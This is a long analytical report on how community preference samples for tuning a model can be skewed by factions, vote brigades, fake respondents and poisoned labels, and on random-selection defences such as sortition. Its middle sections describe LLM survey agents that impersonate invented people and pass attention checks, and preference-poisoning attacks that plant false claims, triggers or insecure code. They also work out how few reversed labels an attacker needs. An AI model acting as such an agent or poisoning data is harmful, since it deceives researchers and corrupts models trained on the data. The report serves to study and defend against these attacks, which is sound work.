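Turnout figures show who took part, but not how far their opinions differed from everyone else's. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2018) compares participants' opinions with those of voters in 97 cities and towns around Boston. In the minutes of planning and zoning meetings, 63% of all comments on proposals to build more than one home opposed the project and 14.6% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places chose to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable housing.

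A person can favour affordable housing in general and object to a particular building, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between the two questions rather than who came. But the pattern was very consistent. Even in Cambridge, where 80% of voters backed the law, only 40% of the comments were supportive.

Einstein and colleagues attribute the opposition to how the harms and benefits of new housing are distributed. A new building affects its neighbours' views, traffic and property values, whereas any fall in rents is spread thinly across a region. Some of the people who would gain most are future residents, who live in other towns and have no reason to attend. In Arlington, the one town where the researchers checked home ownership, renters were 39% of the population but 22% of the speakers.

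Balancing the speakers by age and sex would not have removed this bias. Older people and men spoke more often, but older speakers were no more likely to oppose a project, and men were slightly more likely than women to support one. 83% of the speakers came to only one meeting, so the bias did not come from a few regulars. Each project seems to have brought out its own worried neighbours. A forum could likewise recruit the right mix of ages and still find that, within every age group, the members with the strongest views were the ones who answered.

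Uneven response can also arise without much organisation. In 2018, the European Commission asked the public online whether the EU should stop changing its clocks twice a year. According to the Commission's *Public Consultation on EU Summertime Arrangements Report of Results* (2018), about 70% of the 4.6 million valid replies came from Germany, which had roughly 16% of the EU's population. Germans therefore replied at eleven or twelve times the rate of other Europeans, close to the ratio in the forum example. Officials searched the replies for identical text copied by interest groups and found none.

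The German replies probably did not change the overall answer. About 84% of all respondents wanted to end the clock changes, and Greece and Cyprus were the only countries where a small majority of citizens' replies favoured keeping them. But fewer than 4% of Germans had replied, and the officials warned that open consultations favour the views of people who choose to respond. Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, nevertheless treated the result as a mandate. "If you ask the citizens, then you have to do what the citizens say," he told German television, as Fortune (2018) reported.

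### How early votes change later ones

When preference labels come from votes, an organised group that votes early has a further advantage, because it can influence the votes of members who have never heard of it. Later voters can see the score the group has produced, and a high score moves a comment up the page, where more people read it and vote on it.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured this effect in a randomised experiment, published in 2013 as *Social influence bias*. Over five months on a news site similar to Reddit, they took 101,281 comments and gave some a single upvote, gave others a single downvote and left the rest alone. MIT News reported that the next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and that its final score was 25% higher on average.

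Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but they also prompted other users to correct them with upvotes, and the two responses cancelled out. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who was not involved, suggested that this asymmetry might reflect a generally positive mood on the site. The effect of upvotes appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, general news or a category called "fun". It is unknown whether it would appear on a health forum.

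Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, found that a planted upvote changed the share of upvotes within the same groups of users, which suggests that seeing an earlier vote altered later voters' opinions. The team found little evidence that the planted upvote had raised scores by attracting people who upvote everything. Votes turned into labels are therefore not independent judgments, even when they are sincere and come from real members. Ten upvotes may contain much less information than ten people's separate opinions.

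On Reddit, downvotes on comments had the largest effect. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, added single votes to about 62,000 posts and 67,500 comments, left about 60,000 others alone for comparison, and subtracted the added votes before comparing final scores. An upvote raised the average score of posts by 11% but had no significant effect on that of comments. A downvote lowered the average score of posts by 5% and that of comments by 37%. A few very popular items heavily influence these averages, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

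Glenski and Weninger think the page layout explains the large effect on comments. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a busy thread one early downvote can push a new comment out of sight before anyone offsets the vote. For the same reason, planted votes on comments had little effect after half an hour or an hour. Methods that build labels from Reddit use comments, so hiding a rival answer may work better against them than promoting a favoured one.

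Both experiments tested single votes, so neither can show what happens when a brigade casts many. The effect could be far larger, or community members could recognise the attack and correct it more vigorously than they would correct one stray vote.

### From a burst of votes to a preference pair

Under the matching rule of Kumar and colleagues, a later comment counts as preferred only if it has at least twice the votes of an earlier one, so a small burst of votes can create a label. Suppose a blunt reply on the health forum has 10 votes, and a gentle reply posted afterwards would normally collect 16. The pair produces no label because the gentle reply needs 20, but four extra votes would make it the preferred reply.

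Now suppose four outsiders upvote the gentle reply as soon as it appears. Even if they influence no one, their votes bring its total to 20, which is enough to create a label. If members respond as users did in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues and give it 25% more votes, it gets 20 votes from members and 24 in total. If a moderator later discovers the brigade and deletes its four votes, the score is 20 to 10, all from real members, and the label still stays.

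The finished label counts the same as any other and contains no record of the outsiders. If the same four people did this in five threads, they would create five labels, enough to reverse a sample that favoured blunt answers by 22 to 18.

Most comments receive so few votes that a small group can easily stand out. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) found that on four large news sites only about half of all comments received any vote, and a tenth received ten or more. Researchers may also unknowingly select threads that a brigade has visited. To infer the norms of opioid recovery forums, Mittal and colleagues chose the ten posts in each of five forums whose comments had the widest spread of scores. This is a sensible way to find clear approval and disapproval, but a brigade also widens the spread. Mittal and colleagues had some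 protection that an automatic rule lacks, because people with clinical research experience read the comments and the team also drew on written forum rules and earlier studies.

Votes may also affect who keeps writing. Cheng and colleagues found that users whose comments were poorly received went on to write more, produced worse comments and judged others more harshly, while users who received no feedback were the most likely to leave. Positive feedback had little effect in their study. In contrast, *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), an analysis of 11 million Reddit posts, found that users who received positive feedback posted about 2% more per day than similar users and received scores 57% higher. Both studies matched similar users instead of assigning feedback at random, so their disagreement is hard to resolve. But if feedback does influence who stays, a group that controls attention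 now also influences which replies are available to learn from later.

### Silent members and concentrated power

That possibility matters most for density-guided response optimisation, Gerard and Volkova's method, which learns from the replies a community accepts and so depends heavily on who takes part. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that the method learns nothing from people who read without posting, people who have left and marginalised members, although its use affects them. Moderators and the platform's design also help determine which replies survive. The resulting model may therefore reflect the values of whoever holds power, and Gerard and Volkova caution against treating acceptance as endorsement or consent.

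Their warning about coordinated engagement also covers vote manipulation, and they see the greatest danger in communities where power is concentrated or safeguards against manipulation are weak. They did not test an attack, so we don't know how much coordinated activity one would take, but one of their results suggests that it could be modest. On a forum about human resources, the method came within 5% of its best accuracy with only 50 training pairs, although a history forum needed 1,450. A group that writes much of such a small training set could have considerable influence over what the method learns.

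Gerard and Volkova recommend the method for stable communities that have established norms, enough text to measure density reliably and values compatible with the model's intended use. They advise against it for communities that are small, polarised or fast-changing, or that have harmful norms, and say these still need explicit human supervision. They also advise against using it across a whole platform. They would use it only for analysis unless the community consents, governance is clear and members can seek redress.

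This is sound advice, but it means small communities must rely on explicit labels again. If the organisers collect those labels through an open call, a well-organised tenth of the members can dominate them too.

### Whether organised participation is illegitimate

The people who take part most often may be the best judges of a community's norms, so organised members are not necessarily doing anything wrong. In the planning meetings that Einstein and colleagues studied, speakers included engineers, lawyers and architects, and residents described flooding on particular streets that the developers had not assessed. On a health forum, members who answer newcomers every day may know which advice has frightened people or led them to stop treatment, while a randomly chosen member who joined last week probably does not.

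Organised members may also have more at stake. If a tenth of the forum cares a great deal about getting blunt answers and the rest hardly care, giving everyone equal weight ignores an important difference. Silence is also hard to interpret, since members who ignore a poll may be content with either result.

Organising can also bring in people who would otherwise not take part. Moe's study in Education Next included janitors, cafeteria workers and bus drivers, whose incomes would normally predict low turnout. Among those who lived and worked in the same district, turnout was only about four percentage points below that of teachers and well above that of other residents. A rule that discounted every organised vote would have reduced the influence of these workers as well as the teachers.

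These are good reasons to listen to organised members, but they do not make those members typical. Experienced members may like a forum's norms because those who disliked them have left. Expertise can also be a form of power. One speaker in the Massachusetts meetings had commissioned his own traffic study, which typically costs thousands of dollars. A local correction cannot record that a determined tenth of the forum supplied 57% of the sample. It treats the labels as an estimate of what members prefer and applies the result to everyone, including the 855 members in the example who belonged to no group and never answered.

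Organising is a legitimate way to argue for a change, but it is a mistake to treat the response as a measurement of the whole community. Whether a sample is fair depends on facts that the people collecting it can establish, ideally before they see any answers.

One safeguard is to restrict who is eligible. School employees in Charter Oak could vote only if they lived in the district, and just 22% of the teachers did. That rule limited the union's power without anyone having to judge its motives. A forum could similarly require members to have joined before the call went out, which would exclude most brigades even if their opinions were sincere.

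Unequal notice can also skew a sample. Massachusetts law requires towns to mail a letter to the owners of land near a proposed development, but everyone else has to rely on a newspaper advertisement or a notice at the town hall. The people most likely to object are therefore the most reliably informed about the meeting. If a forum announces its poll in a single thread and one faction shares the link in its private chat, the difference in response rates is weak evidence of how much the other members care.

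Eligibility and notice show whether the contest was fair, but a fair contest can still produce an unrepresentative sample. To detect this, the organisers must know the target population, meaning the people whose preferences the correction is supposed to represent. Otherwise they cannot calculate q and have nothing to compare with a group's 57% share of the responses. If the target is all 1,000 members, a group of 100 that supplies 57% of the sample has captured it, and the organisers need a remedy such as choosing respondents at random. If they decided beforehand to consult only members who regularly answer newcomers' questions, and the same group makes up 55% of those members, 57% is fair representation.

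## Fake respondents and deliberately false labels

Rules about eligibility and notice assume that every respondent is a real person answering honestly. But a community sample may be poisoned with fake respondents, who are invented people that the organisers count as separate members, or with false labels, which record judgments that nobody sincerely made. Faking many respondents used to take a lot of work because someone had to answer every question for each one. AI agents, which use a language model to operate software without supervision, can now do that work for a few cents per respondent.

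### Survey agents that pass for people

Westwood (2025) built such an agent and tested it on the questions that pollsters and social scientists use. The results appeared in PNAS in November 2025 as *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. One part of the agent read the survey page and entered the answers, and a language model chose them. Before each survey, the model received a description of an invented American, including age, education, income, party and home state. It also kept a record of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. The model was o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, and its instructions contained no guidance on particular questions.

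Survey researchers screen out careless people and simple bots with attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them properly should get right. Westwood took 20 of these checks from published research and ran the agent on each 300 times. The agent failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Some researchers also set tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as writing code in an old programming language. The agent declined 97.7% of those.

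A single instruction could then change the opinions the agent gave without changing the identity it claimed. When Westwood told it to favour the Republican Party, it chose the Republican candidate for president in 97% of trials, up from 38%. The mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents among the invented people stayed about the same, so checking the sample's political balance would not have revealed the manipulation.

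The pass rate measures the quality of the answers more than the agent's ability to get past a website's defences. To save time, Westwood generated most answers without running the part of the agent that operates the browser, although a full demonstration worked on a commercial survey platform. Westwood also did not compare the answers with a large human sample.

The best-known figure in the paper concerns seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents. Adding 10 to 52 fake respondents who all backed the trailing candidate would have put that candidate ahead, and adding 55 to 97 would have put the new lead outside the margin of error. These numbers come from a calculation, not from tampering with a real poll. The polls were easy to reverse because the race was close. The calculation resembles the simple count for a yes-or-no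 question, where needing 10 to 52 added answers in a poll of 1,600 corresponds to a lead of roughly 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points.

Westwood's agent depended on a commercial model and took some engineering skill to build, but later agents needed neither. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) used three models that anyone can download. Each had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they ran on one machine with 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. The researchers ran the models 600 times on a survey they had built. Most runs finished the survey, and every completed run passed the attention checks. The experiment took about three hours.

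The models answered questions about images by reading the images' hidden descriptions in the web page. When Panda and colleagues replaced those descriptions with meaningless ones, accuracy on these questions fell towards the 50% expected from guessing, but the models still finished the survey. This defence would do little to protect a preference poll, where the items to compare are usually text.

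Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, compared nine agents with 3,242 human participants. Three of the agents combined downloadable models of 14 to 30 billion parameters with free software, and ran on a single desktop computer with no usage fees. The other six cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. The free agents were about as good as the commercial ones at passing checks. No single check caught all nine agents, but each agent failed at least one. This second result is more encouraging than the account in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, where every detection method in use failed against Westwood's agent.

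The agents' free-text answers differed from humans' far more than their timing or ratings did. Comparison pages usually collect only clicks, so organisers who want this evidence need to ask for written answers too.

### Eleven fake members in a sample of 100

Suppose 100 members of the health forum each judge one pair of answers, and 55 prefer the blunt one. Eleven fake respondents who choose the gentle answer would reverse the result. They would cost 55 cents at Westwood's estimate of five cents per completed survey, and would finish in a little over three minutes at the speed of Panda and colleagues' experiment. If the poll lets each respondent judge ten pairs and the real members stop after one, two fake respondents are enough.

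| Honest split among 100 members | Fake respondents that reverse it | Their share of the enlarged sample | Cost at five cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 11 | 10% | $0.55 |
| 60–40 | 21 | 17% | $1.05 |
| 70–30 | 41 | 29% | $2.05 |
| 80–20 | 61 | 38% | $3.05 |

A wide margin among honest respondents is a good defence against a faction, because few factions on a small forum could find 61 extra supporters. It is a much weaker defence against fake respondents, since the sixty-first is no harder to add than the first. The number of accounts an attacker can obtain sets the limit. Westwood describes a similar limit for polls, where an attacker has to create accounts on a survey panel and the panel has to select them. Westwood expects polls that anyone can join to be the most exposed, and those that recruit by random phone number or postal address to be largely immune. A poll pinned to the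 top of a forum is closer to the first kind.

Small communities also have nothing to compare a strange result with. Westwood argues that a careful attacker would add a few fake respondents to many real ones, because replacing the entire sample would make the answers absurdly one-sided and the attack too obvious. That is probably true of a presidential election, where a dozen other polls show roughly what to expect. But if 80% of a forum's sample wants blunt answers, the organisers may not know whether that is too high.

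Correcting the balance of the sample can give fake respondents more influence. Suppose newcomers are 30% of the forum but only 10% of the respondents, so the organisers count each newcomer's label three times. A fake respondent who claims to be a newcomer then has three times the effect. The agents in Westwood's tests kept up such claims consistently, so self-reported characteristics are poor evidence of who is answering.

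Fake respondents can also bias a sample when nobody intends it. A typical survey pays $1.50, so anyone who can answer it for five cents has a reason to do so many times, whatever the questions are about. The resulting labels may not cancel out, because they can lean the same way. Westwood's 300 invented people, who differed in age, income and politics, agreed 86% of the time that China was America's main military rival. In a repeat of a well-known experiment on public support for military strikes, the agent correctly identified the researchers' hypothesis in more than 84% of trials, and its answers then supported the hypothesis 22 to 24 percentage points more strongly than people's had. A forum that offers gift cards for taking part might therefore collect a block of labels that reflect the biases of one language model.

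So far, fully automated respondents seem to be uncommon. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) puts them at no more than 1% of respondents on most research platforms. People who consult a chatbot while answering are a more likely problem, although published estimates of how often this happens range from 0% to 35%. The paper uses records of 712,930 submissions by workers on Prolific, a leading recruitment platform. It reports that AI-assisted submissions were concentrated among a few workers and that researchers routinely approved them.

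These figures are reassuring about an average study, but less so about a sample that someone wants to control. A rate of 1% could mean one fake respondent in every sample of 100, which would rarely matter, or eleven in one sample and none in the next ten. Prolific's workers mostly take part to earn money, whereas an attacker who wants to change a forum's model will pay to take part. Rilla and colleagues add that low rates may partly reflect the cost and difficulty of running agents, which free software has now reduced.

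### Experiments with false labels

Researchers were poisoning preference data before anyone built these survey agents. Their early experiments gave the attacker more power than a forum member has, including the freedom to write both the questions and the answers in the training data. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added poisoned comparisons equal to 1–5% of a dataset, which was enough to make a language model mention a chosen name in a favourable or hostile way. *PoisonBench* (2024) introduced standard tests for the insertion of chosen content and for a general decline in the model's good behaviour. Other researchers planted a trigger, a phrase that makes the model respond harmfully, by poisoning only the most influential examples. They needed 0.5% of the data, compared with 3–4% in earlier attacks of that kind.

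Such percentages are little help in judging a small sample, because 0.5% of 200 labels is one label. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 0.5% is 500 examples, which gives a neural network many chances to learn a phrase.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with no special access, who chooses what to ask a chatbot and rates its replies up or down like any other user. The developers later train the model on everyone's ratings. Because the attacker cannot write the replies, the attack works only if the model can be led to produce the false statement some of the time, so that the attacker can reward it.

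The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They mixed 200 poisoned ratings, which one determined user could supply, with 1,800 ordinary ones. After training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of two-option questions, up from 5% before. It chose a false headline about the stock market about 81% of the time. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the model's overall ability would have missed the attack.

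The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In most of those tests, it went back to what it had said before the attack. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of its free answers contained the false claim, and a poster for *LLM Hypnosis* reports even lower figures of 8% for the headline and 11% for the animal. Code was an exception, as only 200 poisoned ratings led the model to write a known security flaw into 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, a community correction is the easier target, since it is meant to strengthen or weaken existing habits such as bluntness.

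The training method also mattered. Most experiments used a method that learns from single ratings. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses, the reported effect was 11% on two-option questions and 5% on free answers. The researchers call this comparable, but both figures are far below 65%.

They also varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples separately. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the model chose the false headline 85% of the time when there were 2,000 ordinary examples and 73% of the time when there were 10,000. Without poisoning, it did so 34% of the time, so five times as much ordinary data removed only about a quarter of the attack's effect. A later version of *LLM Hypnosis*, listed for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reports the 73% for a ratio of 1 poisoned example to 100 ordinary ones. With 10,000 ordinary examples, that would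 mean only 100 poisoned ones, so it is safer to rely on the result for 1,000.

Hillel and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the weak dilution. The poisoned examples all shift the model in one direction, while ordinary examples concern other subjects and do not counteract that shift. A local correction with many features behaves the same way. Organisers who worry about false labels on one medicine therefore need more honest judgments about that medicine, and a larger sample on other subjects will not help.

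### Why reversing a label has a fixed effect

These experiments measure effects on particular models. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) worked out how many labels an attacker must reverse to reach a chosen result. They studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference labels without first fitting a separate preference model. It uses the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model, but replaces each response's score with a measure of how much more likely the language model has become to produce that response since training began.

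Their main result applies when the model is log-linear, which here means that each response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The gradient points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and training adjusts the weights by moving them the opposite way. Suppose the model currently gives probability p to the choice recorded in a label, and let Δψ be the feature difference between the chosen and rejected responses. That label contributes

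−(1 − p)βΔψ

to the gradient, where β is a constant that sets the scale. After someone reverses the label, the recorded choice is the other response, which has probability 1 − p, and the feature difference changes sign. The contribution becomes

+pβΔψ

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves βΔψ, which does not depend on the probability p. Reversing a given label therefore shifts the gradient by the same vector whatever the model currently predicts.

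For example, if the model gave the honest choice a 90% probability, the honest label pulls with a strength of 0.1 and the reversed label pulls the other way with a strength of 0.9. If the model gave the honest choice a 10% probability, the strengths are 0.9 and 0.1. In both cases, reversing the label changes the pull by a total of 1.

Yang and colleagues show that a similar identity holds for preference models with linear scores, so it applies to the local correction in this report's health forum. Reversing a label in that correction removes exactly one Δf from the sum that balances the penalty. But for neural networks in general, the shift depends on the model's current state.

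Because the shifts are fixed, an attacker can plan with simple addition. The attacker chooses the weights they want the model to learn, and works out how strongly the honest labels and the penalty would pull the model away from those weights. Call that pull g. The attack succeeds if the shifts from the reversed labels add up to −g. Yang and colleagues assume that each response's list of features has a length of at most one, so no feature difference is longer than two and no reversal can shift the gradient by more than 2β. The number of reversals must therefore be at least

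‖g‖ / 2β

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. An attacker who will accept an approximate result can subtract the permitted error from ‖g‖ first.

Suppose an attacker targets the sample of 40 labels that split 22–18 for blunt answers, with bluntness as the only feature, a neutral base preference model and no penalty. The attacker wants the correction to give bluntness a weight of −0.5, so that the model predicts a preference for gentle answers 62% of the time. At that weight, the model predicts that 15.1 of the 40 labels will favour bluntness. The actual number is 22, so the attacker has to reverse seven labels. If the split stays the same, the number of labels to reverse grows in proportion to the sample size, reaching 69 for a sample of 400.

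With a shrinkage penalty of 10, reaching the same target takes 12 reversals instead of seven, because the penalty also pulls a weight of −0.5 toward zero. Reaching an exact tie still takes two reversals, just as the penalty did not change the number of added labels needed.

When there are many features, the number of labels an attacker must reverse also depends on whether the labels pull in similar directions. Suppose each reversal has a strength of 1 and the honest labels pull against the attacker's target with a strength of 5. If all the labels concern bluntness, five reversals may be enough. If every label pulled at right angles to every other, the attacker would need at least 25, because perpendicular steps cover less distance than steps in a straight line. Yang and colleagues turn this into a test that can prove no attack with a given number of reversals will reach a particular target.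 Passing the test for one target does not rule out an attack aimed at another, and an attacker who cares only about one medicine will look for labels that pull in the same direction.

Yang and colleagues tested their methods on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from votes on Reddit. They first picked seven labels and built a target model that reversing those labels would produce. Two search methods each found the seven labels. A model trained on the altered data differed from the target by about 0.012 on their measure, and from an honestly trained model by 0.224. The test shows that an attacker can find the right labels when a small set exists, but not that reversing seven out of 50 would achieve whatever an attacker wants. Finding the smallest set is very hard in general, but for 50 comparisons both methods took less than a second.

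This analysis assumes an attacker who can edit stored labels and knows the model's features. That fits an intruder or a dishonest organiser better than an ordinary member. Kusaka and colleagues make similar assumptions in their minimum-cost bound, but they start from an attack that already works and ask how little it would take to reproduce it.

### When a small sample teaches another model

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, attacked image classifiers that learn new categories from a handful of labelled pictures, known as the support set. They altered those pictures in ways a person would not notice. When they knew exactly how the classifier worked, they could push its accuracy below chance, but the same altered pictures did much less damage to other classifiers. Poisoning a preference poll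 is easier in one respect, because a false label is already evidence for the wrong preference and does not have to exploit the details of a particular model.

A poisoned preference sample can also damage models other than the one trained on it. A few hundred labels are too few to train a large language model directly, so developers may use them to train a small model that then labels thousands of new pairs. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) studied this arrangement in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. In their usual set-up, people labelled 30% of a dataset, a small model with as few as 125 million parameters labelled the rest, and a stronger model learned only from the small model's labels. This could work better than using human labels throughout. But the stronger model could also learn a false preference that the small model picked up from a poisoned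 sample.

The method of recording labels can make a small bias much larger. Adding five false labels for gentle answers to the sample that split 22–18 for blunt ones would give gentle answers a 23–22 majority. An annotator that considered only bluntness would then give the gentle answer a 51% chance of being preferred. Because the annotator records whichever answer it scores higher, if it labelled 1,000 new pairs of this kind, all 1,000 labels would favour the gentle answer. These new labels would outnumber the original sample by more than 20 to one.

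Afzali and colleagues give each new label a weight between zero and one that depends on the annotator's confidence. A 51% prediction gets a weight of about 0.02, so such labels would have little influence compared with more confident ones. The weighting helps less when the false labels concern a subject that no honest member has judged. Ten false labels about one medicine, fitted with a penalty of 1 and a neutral base model, produce a prediction of 84% and a weight of 0.67. The annotator is confident because nothing in its training data contradicted the false labels, and its confidence does not measure whether labels are honest.

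The human-labelled part of these datasets was also far larger than a community sample. For one widely used dataset, 20% was 34,000 comparisons. The results show that a weak annotator's labels can train a stronger model, but not how many false labels in a small sample would bias that model.

### Which results apply to a community correction

No published experiment appears to have poisoned a community's local correction directly. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with thousands of labels and language models of about 7 billion parameters, and many of the attacks aimed to plant a trigger or a false fact. A correction with 20 fixed features can only raise or lower the adapted model's preference for certain kinds of answers. It can't learn a false fact, such as the existence of an invented animal, and it can learn a trigger phrase only if one of its features happens to detect it. The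 success rates for triggers and false facts therefore shouldn't be applied to it, though they are more relevant to a correction built on thousands of internal features, or to a community that retrains the whole model.

The result about reversed labels applies much more directly, because a local correction with fixed features has the linear form that the mathematics requires. The weak effect of unrelated honest data also follows from the fitting formula, regardless of the Zephyr-7B experiments. The arithmetic of fake respondents depends only on the honest margin and how many accounts the attacker can obtain. Whether the agents would go unnoticed on a real forum is less certain. Long-standing members might recognise strangers, or the organisers might know most respondents by name, and none of the survey experiments tested a community of that kind.

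Some theoretical work suggests that poisoning a dataset by adding false data is harder than the experiments imply. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker who can only add comparisons needs many of them, and that the number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This seems to contradict Hillel and colleagues, who found that an attack's success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

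The two findings are probably compatible, because the attacks have to overcome different amounts of honest data. An attacker who wants to control the model's behaviour in general has to overcome all of it, so the attack gets harder as the dataset grows. Changing the answer to one question only requires overcoming the honest labels that bear on that question, and most of Hillel and colleagues' ordinary examples had nothing to do with the false headline.

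Even the more demanding rule gives a small community little protection, because a fixed proportion of a small sample is only a few labels. If the proportion were a tenth, two fake respondents who judged ten pairs each could supply enough labels to poison a sample of 200.

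## Choosing who is asked

An open call lets people choose whether to join the community sample, and factions, brigades and owners of fake accounts all exploit that choice. Organisers can remove it by drawing names at random from a membership list and accepting answers only from those people. A faction then cannot add members who were not drawn, however strongly they feel.

### Drawing names from a membership list

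Suppose a faction makes up 10% of a large community and the organisers draw a panel of 30. Each seat goes to the faction with probability 0.1, so on average it gets three seats. The chance that it gets ten or more, a third of the panel, is

Σ C(30, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(30−j), summed from j = 10 to j = 30

where C(30, j) is the number of ways to pick j seats out of 30. The total is about 0.00045, or 1 in 2,200. The chance of getting at least half the seats is about 1 in 28 million. In the earlier example of an open call, a group of the same relative size supplied 57% of the sample.

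A random draw also means that an attacker needs more fake accounts. Eleven fake respondents were enough to reverse the earlier open poll of 100 members. If the organisers instead draw 111 names from a forum with 1,000 real members, an attacker needs about 110 fake accounts on the list to expect eleven in the sample, and has to create them before the organisers copy the list.

The panel size a community needs depends very little on the size of the community. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, compared the option a panel likes best with the option that would leave the whole population least dissatisfied. With m options, a random panel whose size is proportional to ln(m/ε)/ε² keeps the expected total dissatisfaction within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, whatever the population's size. A forum therefore needs about as many people on its panel as a country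 would, which is a much larger share of its members. A small random panel can also put the minority view ahead by chance.

### When most of those invited decline

These results assume that everyone selected takes part, but in practice most people say no. Citizens' assemblies, which bring together randomly selected members of the public to advise on policy, have the most experience of this. Their organisers send out thousands of invitations to fill panels of tens or hundreds, according to *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025).

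If a faction's members accept invitations more readily than others do, the response-rate formula also applies to acceptances. The table shows the results when organisers keep inviting random members of a large community until 30 accept.

| Faction's acceptance rate compared with others' | Its expected share of the panel | Chance that it holds a third or more |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 0.05% |
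| 3 times | 25% | 20% |
| 6 times | 40% | 82% |
| 12 times | 57% | over 99% |

Organisers can limit the damage by raising the acceptance rate among other members, because the faction's own rate cannot exceed 100%. If half of the other members accept, the faction's rate is at most twice theirs and its expected share of the sample is at most 18%. If 80% accept, the share is at most 12%. Organisers therefore do better to invite 60 people and persuade 30 of them, with reminders and payment, than to invite 600 and take the first 30 who agree. Fake respondents always accept, so a low acceptance rate among real members increases their share too.

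Some people who accept never turn up. In data from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, Assos and colleagues found higher dropout among young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, and those with the least education or less permanent housing. Organisers often keep alternates to replace them. A forum that does this should draw the alternates at the same time as the panel, so that nobody can lobby for an empty seat.

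### Quotas and false claims

Some groups accept invitations more often than others, and citizens' assemblies correct for this in two stages. The organisers first invite a large random sample of people, and those who volunteer form a pool. The organisers then draw the panel at random from this pool, using quotas for characteristics such as age, education and region, which the volunteers usually report themselves.

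Suppose newcomers are 30% of the health forum but only 10 of its 100 volunteers. A panel of 30 should have nine newcomers, so each newcomer in the pool has a 90% chance of selection, while the 90 established members compete for 21 seats and each have a 23% chance. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) explains that correcting a skew in the pool makes exactly equal chances impossible.

They also reward lying. An established member who claims to be a newcomer joins a group of 11 competing for nine newcomer seats, and raises their own chance of a seat from 23% to 82%. If ten members of a faction do this together, the faction expects 4.5 seats instead of 2.3, and each real newcomer's chance falls from 90% to 45%.

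That example contains all three kinds of manipulation that *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) distinguishes: raising one's own chance of selection, lowering someone else's, and taking seats from another group. People who run assemblies told Baharav and Flanigan that volunteers do misreport. Most who do so seem to act alone, and they tend to claim to belong to marginalised groups that are scarce in the pool, especially where the claim is hard to check.

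Quotas also balance only the characteristics they cover, so a panel with a representative mix of ages can still be as one-sided as the speakers at the Massachusetts planning meetings.

### Which selection rules resist lying

With a single quota, the arithmetic fixes everyone's chances. With several, many different lotteries can satisfy them, and the organisers have to choose one. Baharav and Flanigan compared rules that differ in which chances they try to equalise. Leximin raises the lowest chance as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Minimax keeps the highest chance as low as possible. Their own rule, Goldilocks, restrains both ends by minimising

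(highest chance / average chance) + (average chance / lowest chance)

An example adapted from theirs shows the differences. A large patients' forum wants a panel with 15 newcomers and 15 established members, and also with 15 patients and 15 carers. Of its 1,000 volunteers, 250 are newcomer carers, 250 are established patients, 499 are established carers, and one is a newcomer patient. These quotas require the panel to have as many newcomer patients as established carers, so at most one of the 499 established carers can get a seat, and only if the single newcomer patient does too. One of the 499 then falsely claims to be a newcomer patient.

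| Rule | An established carer's chance if everyone is honest | The liar's chance after the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 0.2% | 100% |
| Goldilocks | 0.13% | 47% |
| Minimax | 0.01% | 6% |

Leximin always selects the liar, because the only way to help the established carers is to include both supposed newcomer patients in every draw. Minimax resists the lie, but when everyone is honest it gives the 499 established carers together only one seat in about 17 draws.

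Baharav and Flanigan prove that this pattern is general. When every group in a pool of n volunteers is large, c people who lie together can raise a member's chance of selection by an amount of order c/n under Leximin, but only √c/n under Goldilocks. If liars are a fixed share of the pool, the gain under Leximin does not shrink as the pool grows, while a pool a hundred times larger cuts the gain under Goldilocks tenfold. A third rule, which maximises the geometric mean of the chances (Nash welfare), is as vulnerable to this as Leximin. In seven of nine datasets from real assemblies, Goldilocks kept the highest and lowest chances each within 10% of the best possible value. But in four of the nine, the quotas meant any rule had to guarantee someone a place.

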